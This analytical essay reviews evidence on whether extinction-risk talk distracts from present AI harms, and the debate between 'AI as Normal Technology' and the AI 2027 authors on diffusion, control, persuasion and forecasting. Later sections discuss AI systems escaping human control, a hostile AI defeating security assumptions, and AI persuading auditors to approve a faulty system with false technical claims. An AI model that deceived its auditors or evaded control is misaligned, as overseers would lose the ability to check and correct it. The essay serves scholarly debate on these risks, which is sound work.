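On the day the statement appeared, the Future of Life Institute answered the charge of neglect in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). Asked whether it was unconcerned about present harms, it replied "Absolutely not", called discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers "deeply concerning", and mentioned its support for the European Union's AI Act. It wrote that the two sets of problems were "not mutually exclusive". This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the institute doesn't care about present harms, but it doesn't settle the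 distraction objection, which is that the institute's campaign leaves less room for other people's campaigns.

### Three things "distraction" can mean

Critics who call extinction risk a distraction have made at least three different claims, and evidence against one is not necessarily evidence against the others.

One version of the objection is that the public can worry about only so much, so frightening stories about the end of humanity leave people less concerned about a faulty face-recognition match. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna come close to this in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, and write that these are the real threat from AI, "not the imagined potential to wipe out humanity". A recent example is Sinha's complaint in September 2026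 that safety concerns had hijacked the debate.

A second version of the objection is that talk of extinction diverts money and policy effort from other AI risks. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2023 that worries from science fiction had "sucked up the oxygen and diverted resources from real, pressing AI risks". In October that year Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said that the emphasis on hypothetical harms shifts "valuable resources and legislative attention". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a House of Lords warning that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

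In this version of the objection, talk of doom could distort policy even if nobody forgets about bias. Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* describes two ways this could happen. If governments see AI as an all-powerful machine, they will race each other to own it, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. Talk of doom also lets company executives and technologists dominate the discussion, and one critic says in the editorial that their open letters are "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

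The third version of the objection is that talking about AI as an agent with a mind of its own may lead people to blame the machine for what a company did. Gebru and her co-authors say this most directly: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." On this view, talk of rogue machines gives companies an excuse, which does damage even if the public cares about bias and regulators are fully funded.

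Safety writers mostly summarise the first version. In *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to the *Nature* editorial, the philosopher Huw Price introduces the critics as people who feel that existential risk "is getting too much attention". Price co-founded a Cambridge centre that studies such risks and signed the pause letter. His description fits the editorial's headline, and *Nature* does want people to change the subject. But "too much attention" leaves out the editorial's reasons, which concern investment, regulation and who gets heard.

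A post on the Effective Altruism Forum strays further from what critics wrote. Its author considers whether critics mean that concern about extinction uses up limited attention, time and money, and concludes that they don't, since nobody says that talking about police incompetence distracts from police corruption. The author instead suspects a contest over status, in which taking extinction risk seriously would raise the standing of its advocates and lower that of critics such as Gebru. But at least two critics, Narayanan and Kapoor, had already argued explicitly that resources were being diverted. One commenter offers a more charitable reading, comparing the critics to a campaigner against police corruption who keeps having to answer questions about officers possessed by demons. The campaigner doesn't believe in demons, so any time spent discussing them is wasted. Many critics see extinction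 risk in roughly this way, so much of the argument over distraction is a disagreement about how likely extinction is.

### Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments

The public-attention version of the objection is the easiest to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. All three samples were balanced for gender and political ideology. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses.

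Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about existential risks from AI, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that all three topics would be presented in the same style. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome. In the later studies they also rated how likely the outcome is within ten years and how great its impact would be.

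Reading headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction hypothesis were right, the same headlines would lower people's ratings of *immediate* harms. The table gives the effect on those ratings. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the large number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

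| What participants rated about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
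| Their impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only negative change of the seven is also the largest on the ten-point scale, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Study 3 found no such drop. It was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one per category, but it included no Britons. Headlines about existential risk therefore did not reliably reduce people's concern about present harm, nor did they reliably increase it, since only the increase in Study 1 survives the correction.

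Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction, and Hoes told the University of Zurich that debate about distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones. The safety writer Zvi Mowshowitz is less careful in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*. He reports that Hoes checked the common claim that existential risks distract from immediate harms, says the claim "simply is not true", and calls the finding "rather definitive". He also thinks the results show that information about existential risk clearly increases concern about immediate risk, which is more than the table supports.

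The design also leaves out critics' worry that extinction stories take space from other stories, as when a newspaper puts one on its front page and has to leave something else off. In the experiment, the existential-risk headlines didn't replace anything, because they were extra reading and the comparison group read nothing. The study shows that a few frightening headlines don't displace a reader's existing worries, but it can't show what months of coverage would do or what editors would have printed instead.

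Other research suggests that extinction risk takes little public attention away from other concerns about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that campaigns centred on existential risk had not produced lasting mobilisation. Concern rose when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Policy and money

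Around the end of 2023, another writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, who works in AI governance and leans towards the safety side, looked for signs of crowding out. The post is the main exception to the habit of testing only public attention, because it covers laws and grants as well as search data. It also includes evidence that points the other way.

On policy, the author looked at President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and the loss of jobs. One might have expected it to neglect these present harms if extinction risk had taken over the agenda that spring. Buolamwini called the order "quite comprehensive". At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four discussions about risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The author counts this as some evidence of crowding out, though weaker than the order's evidence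 against it.

The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, and Gebru's research institute $1.1 million over two years. Both grants came after extinction risk filled the news that spring, and both were larger per year than the foundation's previous grants to the same organisations. Ten American philanthropies then announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding. The author admits that they can't rule out a slow decline, because foundations take months or years to change course. They also don't cover company ethics teams or government research budgets.

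The search data are weaker still. The author estimated how interest in existential risk affected Google searches for other topics, using a simple causal model that the author calls inaccurate. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually vary), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. A third forum post reports a survey of 82 people in which those who answered questions about AI safety first were, if anything, more willing to support policies against AI bias.

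Narayanan has since given up the objection. When the Hoes and Gilardi paper came out, he admitted that "I was wrong about the distraction argument" and said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. Mowshowitz, to his credit, quotes the whole comment, including a distinction he leaves out of his own verdict. Narayanan distinguishes distraction in individual opinions, which the paper studied, from distraction among the coalitions that influence policy. He thinks the second hasn't happened either, and that since the 2023 executive order the safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other while generally refusing to work together. His judgement deserves considerable weight here because he had published the opposite view.

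Other critics have not followed him. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, says that the experiments weigh against "a simple individual-level distraction hypothesis" but do not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

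Evidence from American states gives that worry little support. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares the risks discussed in state AI committees' reports with those in research on how people interact with computers. Of the research papers, 48 per cent dealt with AI pursuing its own goals or conflicting with human ones. None of the committee reports did, while 44 per cent discussed misinformation. Concern about rogue AI can hardly have led the states to neglect present harms. But since they ignored rogue AI, the comparison can't show what would happen in a legislature that took it seriously.

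Some conflicts don't depend on attention, because a remedy for one danger can make another worse. Surveys about headlines and a foundation's grant list aren't relevant to these conflicts. For example, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum says that keeping the number of AI developers small might slow a dangerous race but would also concentrate power, one of the harms Gebru and her co-authors named. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about the pause letter, predicting that fear of powerful models would lead companies to lock them down and make their flaws harder for outsiders to study.

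Safety writers sometimes make the distraction argument themselves. According to a commenter under Mowshowitz's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, has complained that modern small issues "derailed" the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. Mowshowitz thinks concerns about AI ethics have made it harder to get politicians to listen about extinction, because the word "safety" has become toxic in Washington. He may be right that one concern crowds out the other in politics, but he offers no more evidence for this than most critics offered for their claim.

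### Who gets the blame

None of this evidence is relevant to the responsibility version of the objection. People could be as worried about bias as ever, and legislators could be working on it just as much, while everyone increasingly said that "the AI" had discriminated against somebody.

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested part of the idea on 122 students. The students read about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, the chatbot "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the other, the company had designed a tool that generated the recommendation. The students then rated how responsible the chatbot, the company and the patients were, on a scale up to 100.

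The average ratings show no shift of blame from the company to the chatbot. The company scored 72 for responsibility when the story described the chatbot as an agent and 69 when it described a tool, and the chatbot scored about 50 both times. Because the ratings bunched at a few values, Petersen and Almor relied on a statistical model instead of the averages. In that model, students held the company less responsible when the chatbot was the agent, especially if they had more experience of AI. This is weak support for the critics, because the effect appears only in the model and the sample was small. The effect also concerns the grammar of the story, and nobody in the study read about extinction.

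Two papers from 2026 make the mechanism more plausible. In experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, a human user and an AI swapped roles in a story about hacking. When the AI had moderate agency, participants put more blame on whichever of the two did the hacking, so people are willing to blame a machine. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* asked mock jurors to divide fault for a harm, first with the AI as one of the parties and then without it. If jurors thought of the AI as a tool of the company that deployed it, the AI's share should pass to that company. One juror instead reasoned that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility", which gives part of the AI's share to people who did not deploy it.

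These studies concern AI that people treat as an agent, which is a broader subject than extinction. Companies describe their own products this way in advertising, and Petersen and Almor note that some have already argued that they aren't legally responsible for what their AI tells people. To show that safety writers add to the problem, someone would have to test whether reading about rogue AI makes people more lenient towards the company that built it. It could make them less lenient. The pause letter describes "powerful digital minds" that even their creators cannot reliably control, and concludes that the creators should stop building them and pay for the harm they cause.

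## "AI as normal technology" restated by people who expect superintelligence

In 2025, two years after criticising the pause letter, Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", their own account of AI's future. It came out two weeks after *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass humans. The timing was a coincidence, but readers treated the two as rivals, and within months the *AI 2027* team had written a long reply. They quote the essay at length, so their summaries are easy to check. Some are accurate, but others change what Narayanan and Kapoor claimed.

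### Four stages between a new method and a changed society

In their essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of AI into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model; developers turn it into products; people and firms start using the products; and organisations, habits and laws change to make the most of them. The last stage is the slow part of what Narayanan and Kapoor call diffusion. They think something slows down each stage.

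New methods come slowly partly because researchers concentrate on popular ideas, and they neglected neural networks for decades as a result. Products take longer to develop when mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero learned board games within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve in a similar loop, since a better car can drive in more places and collect better data, but this took over two decades because developers couldn't let an unsafe car practise freely on public roads.

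Use also lags behind availability. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Organisations change even more slowly. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

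Narayanan and Kapoor treat high-consequence tasks separately. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. They write that safety is a major reason, because complex models fail in ways that tests don't catch. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions relied partly on the doctor's own diagnosis.

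Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". They accept that AI's abilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they expect the effects to take decades. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025 and interest in their essay surged, Narayanan and Kapoor told the new readers that they might have misunderstood it, and that neither a weak product nor a breakthrough the next day would be a reason to change their minds about the thesis.

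### Power and control

The essay's argument about safety starts by distinguishing intelligence from power, and Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have roughly the same biology as their distant ancestors but can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think "superintelligence" is the wrong thing to worry about. They worry instead that growing abilities will give AI systems more power, and that systems with enough power will escape human control.

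People can try to break this chain in two places, by giving a system good aims or by limiting its power. Many safety writers concentrate on the first, called alignment, because they doubt that anyone can stop a sufficiently capable system from gaining power. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the second. They recommend audits, live monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a threshold, and the security rule of "least privilege", which gives each program only the access it needs. They don't oppose alignment research, but they don't want safety to depend on its success. They also expect organisations to test a system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them "as quickly as possible" would not be given more important tasks.

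### Who is too worried to use AI?

The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues against six theses that it attributes to the essay. Its main writer was Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the scenario's authors. On slow diffusion, the reply says Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "people will be so concerned about safety" that they may take decades to become willing to use AI. A few paragraphs later, it restates the claim as everyone being "so scared of small inaccuracies" that technology takes decades to spread.

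The passage quoted in support is about high-consequence tasks, where it predicts that slow diffusion "will continue to be the norm", but the summary leaves out this restriction. The summary also changes the reason for slow diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute it to the difficulty of testing complex models and to regulatory rules, such as those for medical devices, so a hospital that is eager to use AI may still have to wait. A separate section of the essay explains slow diffusion in other tasks by habits and organisations, without mentioning fear.

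The missing words weaken the reply's first counterexample. In July 2025 the social network X updated its chatbot Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent fantasies. The AI Futures Project asks how this fits a world of cautious adopters. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already described a chatbot and an image generator that companies released with obvious faults, and added that these were fortunately not highly consequential uses. Grok is another case of this kind. The reply makes better use of Grok in its appendix, as evidence against the idea that a system must prove reliable on small tasks before anyone gives it a large one.

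Other evidence in the reply does bear on high-consequence work. The AI Futures Project cites one study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Both professions have many rules, and the project says that individual doctors mostly went around their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor answered with an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor also think this use is reasonable, since an unreliable assistant can still catch mistakes.

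These figures measure different uses, so they don't settle how fast AI is spreading in medicine. The reply's objection that the most aggressive adopters set the pace is still a good one. In *AI 2027* the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and AI companies face few rules and know how to use their own products. Decades of caution in hospitals would not slow these adopters down. Narayanan and Kapoor say openly that they leave military AI out of their analysis, and the AI Futures Project replies that an account of arms races has to include it.

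### Self-improvement and a missing paragraph

The AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years. Its reply to "AI as Normal Technology" calls this "our key point of disagreement, but something of a sideshow" in the essay. That describes both sides fairly. Narayanan and Kapoor devote only a few sentences to self-improvement, and the reply quotes their claim that the argument doesn't depend on how fast methods improve. The reply openly criticises the essay for neglecting what the AI Futures Project considers the main question, which doesn't misstate the essay's position.

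The summary that follows is less fair. According to the AI Futures Project, Narayanan and Kapoor "admit that by all metrics" AI research seems to be going very fast, and "only object" that it might one day get stuck in conformity. In fact they admit only that researchers publish exponentially more papers, and they add at once that it's unclear how far this amounts to progress. They also list other possible limits: shortages of hardware, the cost of computing, and companies sharing less of their research. The reply quotes them at length but replaces the paragraph containing this list with dots, so anyone who reads only the reply will think they had one objection to rapid progress rather than at least four.

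Narayanan and Kapoor are also inaccurate here. They say AI will probably take over more of AI research gradually, rather than in a "singular, discontinuous moment". The AI Futures Project points out that its own forecast has no such moment, because exponential growth is continuous. It adds that continuous change can still be dangerously steep, and compares it to skiing down Mount Everest.

In their September 2025 guide to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the reply was a good-faith effort but "mostly talks past us". They conceded that they could have been much more explicit about self-improvement. They don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems, such as the time a drug trial takes, lie outside the systems, and a better technical design doesn't remove them.

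This answer addresses the question, but the reply had already challenged it. The AI Futures Project expects companies with superintelligent AI to use it against outside obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. If that works, the obstacles are only as strong as people's resistance to very capable lobbying. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power are "(and should be) external". The words in brackets make this partly a recommendation, which people might not follow.

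They also deny that self-improvement is a crux for them, meaning a point that would change their minds. Yet they say in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement, so it must be at least a partial crux. The journalist Derek Thompson, who considers the essay one of the wisest pieces of writing on AI, also brings up self-improvement when he asks what would happen if the essay were wrong.

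### The savanna

The third dispute is about the limits of human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will vastly outperform people at relatively few real-world mental tasks. They write that in many others, such as forecasting and persuasion, chance makes some errors unavoidable and people already do about as well as possible.

The AI Futures Project replied that humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasting ability, so there is no reason to expect the ceiling to be at the human level. This baffled Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay has a section headed "Human Ability Is Not Constrained by Biology". They asked whether Alexander thought they were suggesting that a time traveller from the savanna could predict elections.

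The objection from evolution misses its target, because Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with trained people, preferably working in teams and with simple software. But the reply also makes a historical argument that doesn't rest on biology, and there it quotes their comparison correctly. It says that in 1980 people would have placed the limit of forecasting at professional pundits. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified superforecasters, who did better, and teams of superforecasters did better again. Since every earlier limit was passed, the reply sees little reason to trust the present one. It grants in a footnote that humans might happen to be at the limit, and says only that Narayanan and Kapoor haven't given much evidence for this.

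Narayanan and Kapoor responded that rising human performance was central to their view. They wrote that better polls and better training reduce the unavoidable error, so it isn't fixed. They deny only that forecasting is like chess, where vast amounts of calculation give a machine a decisive advantage. A commenter under the reply, who agrees with the AI Futures Project overall, defends them on this point. The commenter argues that runners and ships do improve, but by smaller and smaller steps, and that Einstein wasn't exponentially smarter than Newton.

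This defence could make the prediction impossible to disprove. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that AI improves the performance of people who use it, and that this could help both sides of the comparison. If the human team can use the best AI, no AI will ever beat it by much. The prediction can fail only if the team is limited to "simple automated tools", as the original wording suggests.

### Objections that survive

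Two more of the reply's six theses are close to what Narayanan and Kapoor believe. The AI Futures Project says they think superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible", and they later wrote that it is incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. The AI Futures Project also says they think control without alignment is enough. They went further in the guide, writing that this kind of control "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

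The reply's argument against control starts from a bad summary of the essay. It says the essay's scenario is a world where AI "remains minimally-intelligent and unagentic", in which ordinary safeguards might work indefinitely. Narayanan and Kapoor actually describe a world in which AI is "far more advanced than it is today" and people still keep it in check. The summary is probably the reply's worst distortion, because it turns a claim about limiting the power of capable machines into a claim that the machines won't be capable.

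The objection is still strong after it is corrected. The AI Futures Project compares two kinds of enemy, an ordinary criminal hacker and Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. Good passwords stop the hacker but not Mossad, so people who face a hostile state also try to make sure that none of their own staff are working for it. Ordinary computer security relies on the assumptions that you know who your friends are, that your enemies have limited resources, and that the law will outlast the attack. A highly capable, hostile AI could break all three. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that nobody should let a system gain so much power in the first place, and that defenders can inspect an AI's internal workings and use other AI to detect deception. The two sides disagree about whether that would be enough, and the AI Futures Project could have argued the point without the word "minimally".

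The AI Futures Project handles two other points more carefully. Narayanan and Kapoor give no dates, so the project infers from their comparison with industrialisation and electricity that they might have 50 to 100 years in mind, and calls this "our guess at their position". It also infers that they want policymakers to pay less attention to "speculative" risks, and says that this too is an interpretation. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true size may turn out to be zero once people know more, and they count catastrophe from misaligned AI as one. They still recommend responses to such risks, including more research and preparations that would help society cope with any kind of shock.

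The project's objection to the category still stands. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast the category with the risk of nuclear war, but forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that nobody has a precise model of AI catastrophe, but they treat AI's erosion of social trust as a serious risk even though nobody has a precise model of that either.

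### What "normal" does to a reader

Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones, though the phrase "profoundly abnormal technology" in the reply's title implies that they do. They explain in the guide that they wrote "normal technology" rather than "*a* normal technology" because they mean the approach of treating AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They add that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but wouldn't have shown what they were arguing against.

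Readers can easily miss that the title "AI as Normal Technology" has no "a" before "normal". In ordinary English "normal" suggests that nothing much will happen, and a reader who stops at the title will get the thesis wrong. The mistake is less excusable for a reader who continues to the second sentence, which compares AI to electricity. The AI Futures Project had read the whole essay, but it too opens by calling its opponents the "AI will be slow" people and says this is "pretty close". It then contrasts them with its own view that AI will advance much faster, although Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about how fast AI will change society.

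Narayanan and Kapoor state their thesis in a weak and a strong form, which makes it harder to restate. In the guide they reduce it to the causal chain between AI's abilities and its effects, and call this "a very weak claim" that seems almost tautological to many readers. But the essay also predicts that large economic effects will take decades, that control will work, and that AI will not outdo trained people at certain tasks. Someone who attacks these predictions is responding to what the essay says, even if Narayanan and Kapoor regard them as less central. The weak claim may also have helped make the essay popular, although Olivia Helens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks it is popular mainly because people want it to be true.

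### Debating champions against AI

The predictions about persuasion and forecasting are the easiest to test. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". They called the self-interest condition critical. An earlier study had measured whether language models could persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, but they pointed out that people often give to charity anyway. They didn't think such tests showed whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

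"AI as Normal Technology" limits its claim about persuasion to getting people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project quotes that condition but then argues about persuasion in general. It asks whether someone who had seen only their native village could have predicted Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan, but neither is an obvious example of persuading people to act against their own interests.

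*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later reported four experiments on persuasion, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for about 14 minutes with either an AI or a person, without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

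Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This barely helped them. The AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did.

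In the last experiment, 18 professional canvassers competed with AI to raise money for Save the Children, a charity their firm had worked for until 2023. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

These results don't refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it. People give up nothing by changing their minds about a policy. Giving away up to £1 is a small loss, but the money goes to charity, and Narayanan and Kapoor had ruled out that kind of evidence more than a year earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude only that AI was the better persuader in text conversations with strangers, and they say that higher stakes or face-to-face meetings might give different results. The human debaters also worked alone and without tools, and they couldn't use prepared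 answers because the researchers blocked copying and pasting. Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind teams with simple software. A safety writer who reports that the study proved them wrong about persuasion would have to leave out both the stakes and the tools in their prediction.

The results do refute much of the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor listed persuasion among the tasks where people are already close to the limit, but world champions turned out to be well short of it, at least in writing. They also argued that human slowness doesn't matter in most areas, but speed and volume seem to account for most of the AI's advantage in these conversations. They did say it was unclear how much allowance to make for minor human limits such as impatience. Slow typing might count as one, but an AI that types fast still persuades more people.

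Because of the self-interest condition, the prediction could also be true and still do little to support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control. They wrote that control is much easier if fears of superhuman persuasion turn out to be unfounded. But an AI that wants an inspector to approve a faulty system doesn't have to talk the inspector into any personal sacrifice. It only has to make a false technical claim convincing, and participants in the study were bad at spotting false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves mention the danger that AI with bad aims could influence the people who audit it.

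Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The researchers also couldn't detect any remaining effect on a new donation, for AI or for canvassers. They don't know what effect many conversations would have.

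### The forecasting race

The claim about forecasting has no self-interest condition, so it can be tested more directly. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest scores. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

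| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap between the professionals and the bots last summer was far too small to distinguish from chance. The professionals were winning easily when Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction in April 2025, so the bots have closed almost all of the gap since then. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

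Other contests look slightly better for AI. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI was probably on a par with skilled humans on the institute's own test. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. On 20 August a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to humans and AI. By November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions. He thinks it's still unclear how well they do on less usual ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

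Parity is consistent with the prediction that AI wouldn't *meaningfully* outperform trained people. The bots should level off about where they are now if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people are near the limit, and keep improving if the AI Futures Project is right. The change from spring to summer was too small to show which is happening. Betting profits may provide earlier evidence. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Making that much requires beating the crowd by a wide margin. But Kalshi's questions aren't all about geopolitics, and the people on the other side of the bets weren't necessarily trained forecasters.

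### What both sides signed

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer the reply point by point, because they expected to talk past Alexander in turn. They preferred moderated conversations, and one series of these led them and three *AI 2027* authors, including Kokotajlo, to publish *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk in November 2025. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who had brought them together, wrote the first draft, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views.

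They agreed on eleven points. Several are about "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything humans can, as well as top humans, but faster and cheaper.

1. Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology.
2. Strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future.
3. AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing tests.
4. It may still fail at everyday tasks, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
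5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved alignment.
7. AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems.
8. Developers should be open about safety and accept independent audits.
9. Governments need experts who can follow the industry.
10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
11. A secret explosion in AI's abilities would be bad, and governments should watch for one.

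Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the phrase "a normal technology" in the first two points, two months after explaining why they had avoided it. In the second and more important point, they agreed that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade, their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". That commitment answers the complaint that their thesis is a tautology, because it gives a result that would count against it. Their view keeps some protection from this test, because they think a laboratory can't build strong AGI alone. They argue that whether a system has such abilities depends partly on its environment, and that learning from the real world takes time. They also gave the AI Futures Project something like the date it had asked for, by saying they expect humans to be better than the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

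The *AI 2027* team made concessions too. Their median estimates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, all later than the year in their scenario's title, and they accepted that AI would spread fairly gradually until then. Everyone also agreed that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That expectation now looks wrong, since by August 2026 de Neufville was writing that language models can solve important open problems in mathematics.

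The main disagreement remains in Asterisk's text. Both sides want controls that work on misaligned AI, but *AI 2027* expects such controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Each side describes this disagreement without making the other look foolish, which was not always true in the reply and the guide.

### A year later

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their position most on self-improvement. In April 2025 they thought a gradual increase in automation was more likely, and said no more about it. In September they said researchers were nowhere close to self-improvement. In November they signed a warning that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, though they had previously written that the speed of progress in methods was not directly relevant to AI's effects.

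By November 2026, AI self-improvement was the first item on Narayanan and Kapoor's research agenda. Together with Rishi Bommasani, they announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. Kapoor and colleagues write that they take self-improvement seriously "precisely because" their model of progress differs from that of most people who forecast it. Most tests of whether AI can do AI research use tasks with answers that are easy to check. The group thinks AI is much weaker at open-ended research, so they had AI agents attempt some and write papers about it. Expert reviewers rejected the papers. The group plans to repeat the test regularly with better models, so it is now looking for evidence that could show its own thesis to be wrong. The *AI 2027* reply was right in 2025 to call self-improvement a sideshow in "AI as normal technology", but that description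 no longer fits Narayanan and Kapoor's work.

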